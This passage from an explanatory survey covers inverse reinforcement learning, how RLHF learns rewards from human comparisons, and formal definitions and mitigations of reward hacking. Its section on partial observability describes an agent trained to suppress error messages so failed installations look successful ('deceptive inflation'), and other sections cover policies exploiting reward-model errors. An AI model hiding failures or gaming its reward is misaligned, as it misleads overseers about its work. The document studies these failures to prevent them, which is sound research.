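Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters and on PaLM 2, using summaries, school mathematics problems and translations. It performed as well as fine-tuning or slightly better, and produced more varied replies. An update of the smallest T5 took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning and 451 for an adversarial method. The adversarial method was also very hard to keep stable on PaLM 2. Training partly on the model's own replies added variety but hardly any accuracy, probably because a model can't delete a wrong word once it has written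 it and so has little to learn about recovering from mistakes.

It is harder to judge whether the implied reward means anything, since nobody knows the true reward behind a human summary. Wulfmeier and colleagues checked whether the reward correlated with standard quality scores. For summaries, its rank correlation with word overlap with a reference summary was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for the reward implied by plain fine-tuning. Its correlation was 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. The reward clearly contains some signal, but overlap with a reference text itself measures how well the model imitates.

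### Learning to reason from worked answers

More recent experiments use IRL for tasks where developers want to train with reinforcement learning but can't check answers automatically. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) had one language model act as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and has to pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks wrongly. In an earlier design, the critic saw only one answer at a time. As the policy improved, the critic had less and less evidence for telling whose answer it was, which made training unstable.

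A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on expert answers with inverse reinforcement learning, solved 54.4% of puzzles in which four given numbers must be combined to make 24. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers reached 40.7%, and reinforcement learning with an answer checker reached 57.7%. On harder mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative without a checker and 66.2% for training with one. In poetry, which no program can check, the model's poem beat the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, compared with 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

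In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) wanted a reward that could also show where an argument goes wrong. A critic trained only to distinguish expert solutions from the model's may learn to recognize the expert's style. They therefore counted the model's solutions as good examples if the final answer matched the expert's, and used expert solutions with errors they had inserted as bad ones. In mathematics, checking for a match with the expert's answer is close to using an answer key, so the reward isn't learned purely from how experts reason.

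The method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset when it used the best of three ways of spacing the scores along a solution. On school mathematics problems with human-written solutions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with a single score at the end, 70.1% with fine-tuning, and 38.4% with a score on every token. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not, and this happened more often with denser scores. But denser scores helped to locate errors. For the best model, the sharpest drop in reward fell in the right stretch of text for 86.1% of inserted errors, compared with about 56% expected by chance.

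### Demonstrations from a machine

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (July 2026), Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal tried to learn a reward simple enough for a person to read. The demonstrations in their main experiment came from GPT-5.1 rather than humans. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children. Their method, PARED, reduces each reply to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the shares of five topics, and length. A separate discriminator for each audience learns to tell GPT-5.1's replies from those of the model being trained, using only these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the discriminator's estimate of whether a reply came from GPT-5.1, and PARED refits the discriminator as the model changes.

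The trained model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each audience, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained model's replies with the original model's on 400 new prompts, judging each pair in both orders. The table gives the share of wins, excluding ties. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. GPT-5.1 generated the preferred replies, and the Qwen model generated the rejected ones.

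| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED therefore did worse than fine-tuning when used in its place, but it helped when used after fine-tuning. Its lead over DPO was small, and the 95% intervals overlap. The ranking was different with Google's Gemma 3-4B, where PARED after fine-tuning won 61.8% of comparisons and training directly on the two scores won 75.9%.

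Because the reward was readable, Wiliński and colleagues could see why it failed in a run where they kept the discriminator fixed. The average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens because the discriminator's weights counted greater length as a sign of expertise. By the end, the discriminator usually rated the model's replies as more expert-like than GPT-5.1's own. Refitting the discriminator during training kept replies at around 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. With length removed from the eight numbers, even a fixed discriminator reached 83.7%.

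### Inferring goals or imitating better

Sun and van der Schaar argue that post-training, the tuning of a language model after its initial training, is largely an IRL problem. They count both RLHF and DPO as IRL because both infer preferences or objectives from human feedback. In their view, IRL differs from imitation because it produces a reward. The reward can guide a search for reasoning better than any in the model's training examples, and a user can use it to pick the highest-scoring of several replies.

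By this definition the experiments above are IRL, and some of their rewards carry over to new settings. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards learned with two other models to choose the best of 16 answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy rose by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points in all 18 combinations they tried, including on tasks other than the one where the reward was learned. The rewards probably couldn't have improved accuracy this way if they only recorded how one model differed from its teacher.

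But this work hardly addresses the problem that made IRL hard, which is separating what people want from the mistakes they make. The methods treat the demonstrator as an expert and reward whatever she does, so if she pads her answers out of habit, the reward will favour padding. Often there is no person whose goals the method could infer. Cheng and colleagues present their reward models as a more faithful way to capture human values, but those reward models learned from safe refusals that the language model itself wrote. Wiliński and colleagues describe PARED more modestly as "classical adversarial imitation learning". In one of their tests, the discriminator ranked a random GPT-5.1 reply above another model's 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When it chose among 16 replies from that other model, its choice beat a random one only 58% of the time. They suspect the 16 replies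 were too alike, but recognizing which model wrote a reply is also easier than judging its quality.

When IRL is used to learn from demonstrations, it is more accurately described as improving imitation than as inferring what people want. This is a legitimate use of IRL, and Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm had the same aim. RLHF can more reasonably be described as inferring what people want, because a person who compares two replies can reject one that most demonstrators would have written. Cognitive science offers a link to the older question of how to infer goals from behavior. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) points out that people constantly infer each other's goals from actions and remarks, and suggests using models of how they do this as a benchmark for learned rewards.

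### Inferring the reward of a trained model

One line of work does try to discover what an agent is pursuing, with a language model as the agent. The assumptions of IRL fit this case unusually well, because a model that RLHF has fully optimized follows the formula for $\pi_r$ above exactly, whereas people are not Boltzmann-rational. Suppose the tuned model writes an apology ten times as often as the starting model did, and a blunt answer just as often as before. The apology's reward must then exceed the blunt answer's by $\lambda \log 10$, or about $2.3\lambda$. Researchers can also train the model themselves and compare the inferred reward with the one they used.

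Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained a reward that penalizes toxic text and tuned the models on it with RLHF. Without using that reward, they then looked for another that scores the tuned model's non-toxic replies above the starting model's toxic ones by a clear margin. When used to classify sentences as toxic or non-toxic, the inferred rewards were 84% accurate for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. When the researchers started over and tuned the smaller model with the inferred reward, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward.

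The experiment doesn't show that the method could find an objective nobody suspected, because the researchers built the answer into the data by pairing toxic with non-toxic text. The inferred rewards also classified sentences slightly better than the original reward, whereas a faithful reconstruction would have copied its mistakes. The reward was only partially identifiable. Eight rewards from the same run performed about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxicity and others mainly rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this as a strength because it offers a choice of interpretations. That may help someone who wants to train a new model, but an auditor needs to know which reward the existing model follows.

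Two later proposals handle the ambiguity more carefully. *IR³* (2026), which aims to detect reward hacking, mixes one reply from the tuned model with several from the starting model and trains a reward network to pick out the tuned model's reply. This avoids calculating $Z(x)$, which would require summing over every possible reply. The method only needs to recover a reward that accounts for the change in behaviour, not the exact one used in training. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over rewards, much as the robot in the flat kept a probability that the resident cared about the rug. It then tests whether that distribution is trustworthy and whether the inferred reward is useful for training. If the distribution stays wide, many rewards still fit the model's behaviour, and an auditor shouldn't rely on any one of them.

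## What a reward model can learn from human comparisons

RLHF learns its reward from people's comparisons of replies. Under ideal conditions, comparisons reveal more about what a person wants than demonstrations do. Those conditions always fail to some extent, and from 2022 on, several academic groups worked out what happens when they do.

### From choices to scores

RLHF turns choices into scores using the two-option Boltzmann formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. With $\beta = 1$, $P(A \text{ over } B) = 1/(1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$, so only the gap between the two scores matters. Suppose 73% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and 88% prefer B to reply C. A must then score log(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point, higher than B, and B must score about 2 points higher than C. This puts A about 3 points ahead of C, so the formula predicts that 95% of raters would prefer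 A to C, although nobody has compared them. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, and the model can then score replies that no rater has seen.

The size of each reward gap depends entirely on how often raters disagree. If everyone preferred A to B, a larger gap would always fit the data better, whether A was slightly better or much better. The formula treats raters as people who want the same thing and disagree only by mistake, more often when two options are close.

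### A comparison as one kind of choice

The link to older theory is reward-rational choice, the framework in which Jeon and colleagues applied the Boltzmann formula to many kinds of human behaviour. Each kind needs a set of options and a grounding function, which translates an option into something the robot could do. If a person tells a robot not to go over the water, the options are all the things she could have said, and the grounding function translates her sentence into the routes that avoid the water. If she presses the off switch, the function translates that into the robot's route so far, followed by standing still.

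The options in a comparison are simply the two routes or replies on the screen, and each is already a piece of behaviour. With a demonstration, the robot has to guess which alternatives the person had in mind, and it may guess wrong. But a comparison usually gives less information than a demonstration. If two routes both reach the goal and only one crosses the rug, a person's choice between them can show that she dislikes the rug but not that she wants the robot to reach the goal.

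In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), Milli let a learning system choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning the reward. OpenAI used the same order for InstructGPT, although it imitated the demonstrations rather than inferring a reward from them. Milli also applied a looser version of the approach to data from millions of Twitter users. She assumed rational choice only for one strong signal, such as "don't show me this", and used it to learn what other signals, such as likes and shares, meant.

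Unlimited comparisons of complete episodes by Boltzmann-rational raters determine the total reward of every episode up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. This holds only if the raters share one reward function, judge each episode by the reward it collects, and see everything that happened in it. The comparisons must also cover everything the policy might do.

### Raters who want different things

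*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. In its main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from well-off families. The users rate replies that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

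Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 point to the 80% of users who find it a small nuisance and 10 points to the other 20%. On average it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But the comparisons record only which response each user prefers, not how strongly. Only 20% of them favour the mention, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it a score 1.4 points lower than leaving it out.

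With more than two replies, a reward model can favor one that most raters like less than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on unlimited, evenly spread comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model puts B first even though most raters prefer A. The majority could get A ranked first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%.

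Hidden context does not distort the ranking if it adds the same kind of noise to every reply. Otherwise, no algorithm can reliably recover average utilities from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on language-model reward models, using public data from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the reward model's input didn't show which standard applied. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They proposed a remedy called distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each reply. A cautious user can then judge a reply by a score near the bottom of its range.

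| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from cautiously using the low end of the estimated range, since estimating a range without doing so made results worse. The experiment supports the theory quite directly, but Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them.

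### Judging the outcome or the decision

Even a single rater may not be judging what the algorithm assumes. When RLHF began with simulated robots, raters compared short clips of behaviour, and the standard assumption was that raters preferred the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a penalty, for the scrape, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car about to crash.

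Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\bigr]$$

As before, $Q^*$ is the value of an action followed by perfect choices, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest such value in state $s$. In the three-state flat, suppose a rater compares two clips that show only the resident's first move, which is crossing the rug in one and walking to the hall in the other. Crossing earns 5 points at once and walking to the hall earns 0, so a rater who goes by partial return prefers crossing 99% of the time. But the hall leads to 10 points in the study. Without discounting, walking to the hall has a regret of 0 and crossing has a regret of 5, so a rater who goes by regret prefers the hall 99% of the time.

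Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based preferences always identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward. Preferences based on partial return can fail to do so, for instance when raters make no mistakes or when episodes vary in length. They also collected preferences from crowd workers on a grid-world delivery task. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial-return model did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that suited people better. The regret model assumes that raters can recognize a good decision, which is less likely in fields they don't know well.

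*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that RLHF worked despite using the wrong model because the mistake is often harmless. In the flat, an algorithm that wrongly assumes partial return would learn a reward of 0 for walking to the hall and −5 for crossing the rug. These numbers are actually the negative of regret, but a robot that maximizes them still goes round the rug. The mistake can be harmful because comparisons of equally long clips don't fix the zero point. If every learned reward is 1 point too high, a robot that can walk in circles will do so forever and never finish its task.

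For language models, the practical difference has been small so far. The two models mostly coincide when each episode is one reply, but they can diverge in longer conversations. A clarifying question gives the user nothing yet, so a rater who counts only the benefit so far would mark it down, while a rater who judges whether it was the right move might not. Developers of early chatbots trained each reply as if nothing followed it. Knox and colleagues point out that this makes sense if the learned score already reflects the quality of the decision, and the same code works under either interpretation.

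Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make raters' choices fit a preference model. Showing people each clip's regret or partial return brought their choices closer to the intended model, but this requires knowing the true reward. Training people to apply a model also worked, but in a follow-up where they had to apply it in a new domain, the effect disappeared for one of the models, perhaps because of fatigue. Rewording the question had significant effects only in some settings. A later version of the paper draws on work from 2026 by D'Alonzo and colleagues to argue that ratings are more like survey answers than readings of a stable preference, which would make the wording of the question part of the reward's design.

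### Raters who see only part of what happened

A user who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages it read or the commands it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF teaches in this situation. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational rater with one fixed reward who sees only a log of each episode. She forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the episode by its expected reward under that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the policy to maximize how valuable its behavior appears to her, rather than its true value.

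In their example, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation doesn't appear in the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts a further 5 points. (The size of this penalty and the probabilities below are made up.) When the log doesn't mention CUDA, she can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or hid a failure.

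| | Stop after the drivers | Try CUDA, normal log | Try CUDA, errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value, 50% chance of success | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Apparent value if she suspects a hidden failure with probability 10% | 0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| True value, 20% chance of success | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Apparent value if she suspects a hidden failure with probability 60% | −5 | −1 | −1.8 |

In the first case, the best policy is to try CUDA with a normal log, but RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors because the trusting user rates silent failures too highly. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the learned policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy and makes the user overestimate its results by more on average. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

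In the second case, the CUDA installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But the suspicious user would assume the short log hides a failure, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt the installation openly, just to show that it has nothing to hide. This is overjustification, in which the policy gives up true value to make the user underestimate its results less. The same thing happens when a PhD student spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

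Lang and colleagues proved that if each state always produces the same observation, and RLHF chooses a worse policy because the truly best one doesn't look best, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best than for the truly best one, so the policy that looks best must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The theorem also covers direct preference optimization (DPO).

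The result depends on the user's beliefs staying fixed while the policy changes. If she learned that the agent always hides its errors, she would treat every silent log as a failure, and the apparent value of hiding errors in the first case would fall from 5.5 to its true value of 1. Real raters may eventually notice that the agent hides errors, but probably not if the logs are thousands of lines long.

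The natural fix is to account for the rater's limited view when modeling her choices. In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three, once by luck. The correction requires an accurate model of the rater's beliefs, and even that may not be enough. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so a reward model cannot learn from any amount of feedback that the user would value the two differently.

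All these experiments used a simulated human and a handful of states. Lang and colleagues cite two other 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence from language models that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators see only part of what happened or have little time. These studies make the prediction plausible for real systems, but they don't test the theorem's exact conditions.

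### Accurate reward models and bad policies

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a policy can turn out badly even when the raters are ideal and the reward model predicts their judgements almost perfectly on new examples. A test measures the reward model's average error on data like the training data, but optimization moves the policy towards high-scoring replies that may hardly ever occur in that data, a change known as distribution shift.

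Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and one reply in 10,000 in the data is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. (The emoji come from Lukas Fluri's blog post about the paper.) The true reward for these replies is 0. If a reward model scores them at 1.1 and gets everything else right, its average error is only 0.00011, but a policy that fully optimizes this reward writes only these harmful replies.

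A small enough error does guarantee low regret, provided that every action has some chance of appearing in the data. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the data in which action $a$ occurs in state $s$, and let $L$ be the largest acceptable regret, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The average error, as a fraction of the reward's range, is safe if it is below

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range of policy values}}{\text{range of rewards}} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

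The accuracy required therefore depends on the rarest action. If that action makes up one in a million examples and the acceptable regret is 0.1, the bound on the error is at most about 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues showed that the bound can't be loosened by more than a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Choosing the data carefully doesn't always help. If 100 bad policies have no actions in common, at least one of them must account for 1% of the data or less, so an average error of 1% can't rule out all of them.

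RLHF's penalty on drifting from the starting model gives only limited protection against errors in the reward model. Suppose the starting model writes a harmful reply one time in a million, and the reward model scores all other replies equally. By the formula for the penalized optimum, the tuned model will write the harmful reply half the time if that reply scores about $13.8\lambda$ higher than the rest. Smaller errors on rare replies are therefore mostly harmless. But if the reply were a thousand times rarer, the necessary error would be only 1.5 times as large, while its effect on the average error would be over 600 times smaller. Fluri and colleagues proved that RLHF with this penalty has no general guarantee of low regret if every prompt has some bad reply that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to write, which is almost certainly true of language models.

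If the error is small enough and the data cover everything, training with such a penalty gives a policy with lower regret than the starting model, unless the starting model is already the penalized optimum. A stronger penalty makes errors harder to exploit but leaves less room for improvement.

These are worst-case results, in which a dataset counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it well, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas Fluri suggests that the mismatch may partly explain why jailbreaks are so hard to eliminate, but he calls the results only weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses. He also notes that deep learning often does much better than the worst case. The experiment on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings offers another explanation for some jailbreaks, and both could be right.

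Experiments outside language models provide evidence that reward models can fail in this way. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used learned reward models to train new policies from scratch in small tabular worlds and simulated control tasks, and some of these policies failed. Most earlier work had judged a reward model by the policy trained alongside it, which can hide such faults. McKinney and colleagues found that the severity of the failures might depend on the reward model's design and training data, and they recommended that evaluations include retraining more often.

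## Reward hacking and its competing definitions

Researchers usually call it reward hacking when training exploits errors in a learned or hand-written reward. The standard example is an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. The term had no formal definition until 2022 and now has at least two, but most people who apply it to language models don't rely on either.

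### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average total reward of a policy $\pi$. A proxy is hackable if two policies exist such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its return can never lower the true return.

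Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot picks a fixed set of rooms, because the owner never loses more from a neglected kitchen than they gain from another clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score to cleaning just the attic (true value 1) than to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2).

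Ignoring differences in importance can be harmless too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These reassuring cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom gives the first robot 1 point and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. The proxy ranks the worse robot higher, so it is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that in every finite MDP, if all randomized policies are allowed, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all policies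 the same.

The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights are the policy's occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which records how often it visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small shift in these weights raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't prevent this, because such shifts are still possible among them. If the set of policies is finite, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

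Skalse and colleagues concluded that a reward for a narrow task can't safely stand in for broad human values and that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They advised using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before deployment.

They also called their definition "arguably too strict", which is fair. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only fault is undervaluing some excellent behaviour that training would never find. For example, they note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Almost every real proxy is hackable by this definition, so a designer can't use the label to tell dangerous proxies from tolerable ones.

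### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose a proxy. A designer imagines typical behaviour and picks a measure that correlates with success under that behaviour. For traffic, that might be average speed, because commutes are usually shorter when cars move faster.

This definition needs a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of at least one of its optimal policies.

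To apply this to the cleaning robot, suppose the base policy flips a coin to decide whether to clean each of the three rooms, so it cleans 1.5 rooms on average. Each of the eight possible sets of rooms counts as one action.

| What the proxy rewards | Skalse, fixed sets of rooms | Skalse, random choices allowed | Correlation with true reward | Lowest true value of an optimal policy | Laidlaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
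| Clean attic | Hackable | Hackable | 0.58 | 1 | Hackable |
| Clean attic and bedroom | Unhackable | Hackable | 0.82 | 2 | Not hackable |
| Dirty rooms | Hackable | Hackable | −1 | 0 | Not a proxy |

Laidlaw's definition improves on the older one in the last two rows. Someone who rewards a robot for dirty rooms has asked for the wrong thing, so it would be odd to blame the robot for exploiting a flaw. The proxy for attic and bedroom is imperfect, but optimizing it still leaves the house cleaner than before.

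The drawback is that whether a proxy counts as hackable depends on the base policy. If the base policy instead cleans each of the three rooms 30% of the time, it averages 0.9 rooms. A robot that cleans only the attic now does better than the base policy, so the attic proxy is no longer hackable, even though neither reward has changed. This makes sense if the base policy is what the designer would otherwise use, but a low baseline can also make a bad result look acceptable.

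### The bound and the penalty it suggests

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be a policy's improvements over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Provided the policy never does anything that the base policy never does, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

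The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. One way to understand the bound is to split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part unrelated to it. Under the base policy, the unrelated part averages out. A new policy can inflate that part only by moving away from the base policy, and the square root of the divergence limits the increase.

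Two robots can both score a perfect 1 on the attic proxy but have different divergences. The first always cleans the attic and still flips a coin for each of the other rooms. Its divergence is 1, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.28 rooms (the actual gain is 0.5). The second cleans only the attic. Its divergence is 7, and the bound guarantees nothing. This robot cleans half a room less than the base policy.

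Laidlaw and colleagues recommend maximizing the proxy return minus a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the new policy and the starting policy produce. The right $\lambda$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the starting policy, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The usual penalty in RLHF also keeps the policy near its starting point, but it uses KL divergence and compares only the probabilities of actions.

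Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy does something the base policy almost never does. Suppose a language model always gives a reply that its starting model would write one time in a million. The KL divergence is 13.8, while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 1,000. If the reply were a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence would rise only to 20.7, and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to about 31,600. This faster growth helps because a reward model's errors on rare replies can go unnoticed.

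The case for occupancy measures is that small changes in action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a program that doses insulin for a diabetic patient and whose proxy overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure reflects this drift because it includes the states the policy reaches. They also prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can give a general guarantee like theirs. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of comparison coincide, so this argument matters mainly for longer conversations and for agents that use tools.

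Calculating $r$ requires knowing the true reward. The bound's right-hand side may also never rise above zero, in which case the safest choice is to keep the base policy.

### Traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose and chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in three simulators from earlier work on reward hacking, and in RLHF. In the traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars learned to raise average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which kept the highway clear while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The pandemic simulator's proxy reward left out the political damage from some lockdown decisions. For RLHF, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

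The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better throughout.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
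| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in all four settings. The glucose setting gives the most convincing evidence for the new penalty, which recovered most of the possible improvement there while the usual penalty recovered none. The evidence for basing the penalty on occupancy measures is generally stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared divergence. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on the states visited did best, at −10.24, and chi-squared's small lead in RLHF is within the variation between runs.

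The figures also use the best penalty strength found for each method. A designer who can't see the true reward would have to guess this strength, although the new penalties worked over a wider range than the old ones.

### Worst-case rewards and repaired rewards

Two later projects take on what this method leaves open. In *Correlated Proxies* the proxy is fixed, but many different true rewards could have the same correlation with it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst of them. They found a formula for this worst reward, which turns the problem into ordinary optimization with a modified penalty. In the notation above, their guarantee is

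$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\geq\; r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

A policy has to move away from the base policy to improve at all, and the subtraction under the root keeps this version from penalizing the part of the move that the proxy's gain accounts for. For the robot that always cleans the attic and flips coins for the rest, the guaranteed gain is 0.5 rooms, which equals the true gain, up from 0.28 in the previous version.

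In five test environments, the method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's, as expected, since it optimizes worst-case return. It also had higher average returns and less variation across a wide range of correlations, which is more telling. If the designer knows which features the true reward depends on, a variant of the method also shows which of them the worst-case reward would exploit.

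*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects the proxy instead of restraining the policy. The method repeatedly trains a policy on the current proxy, asks a person to compare that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and learns a correction to add to the reward. If the attic robot neglects the rest of the house, the person will prefer an evening when the reference policy cleaned the bedroom and kitchen.

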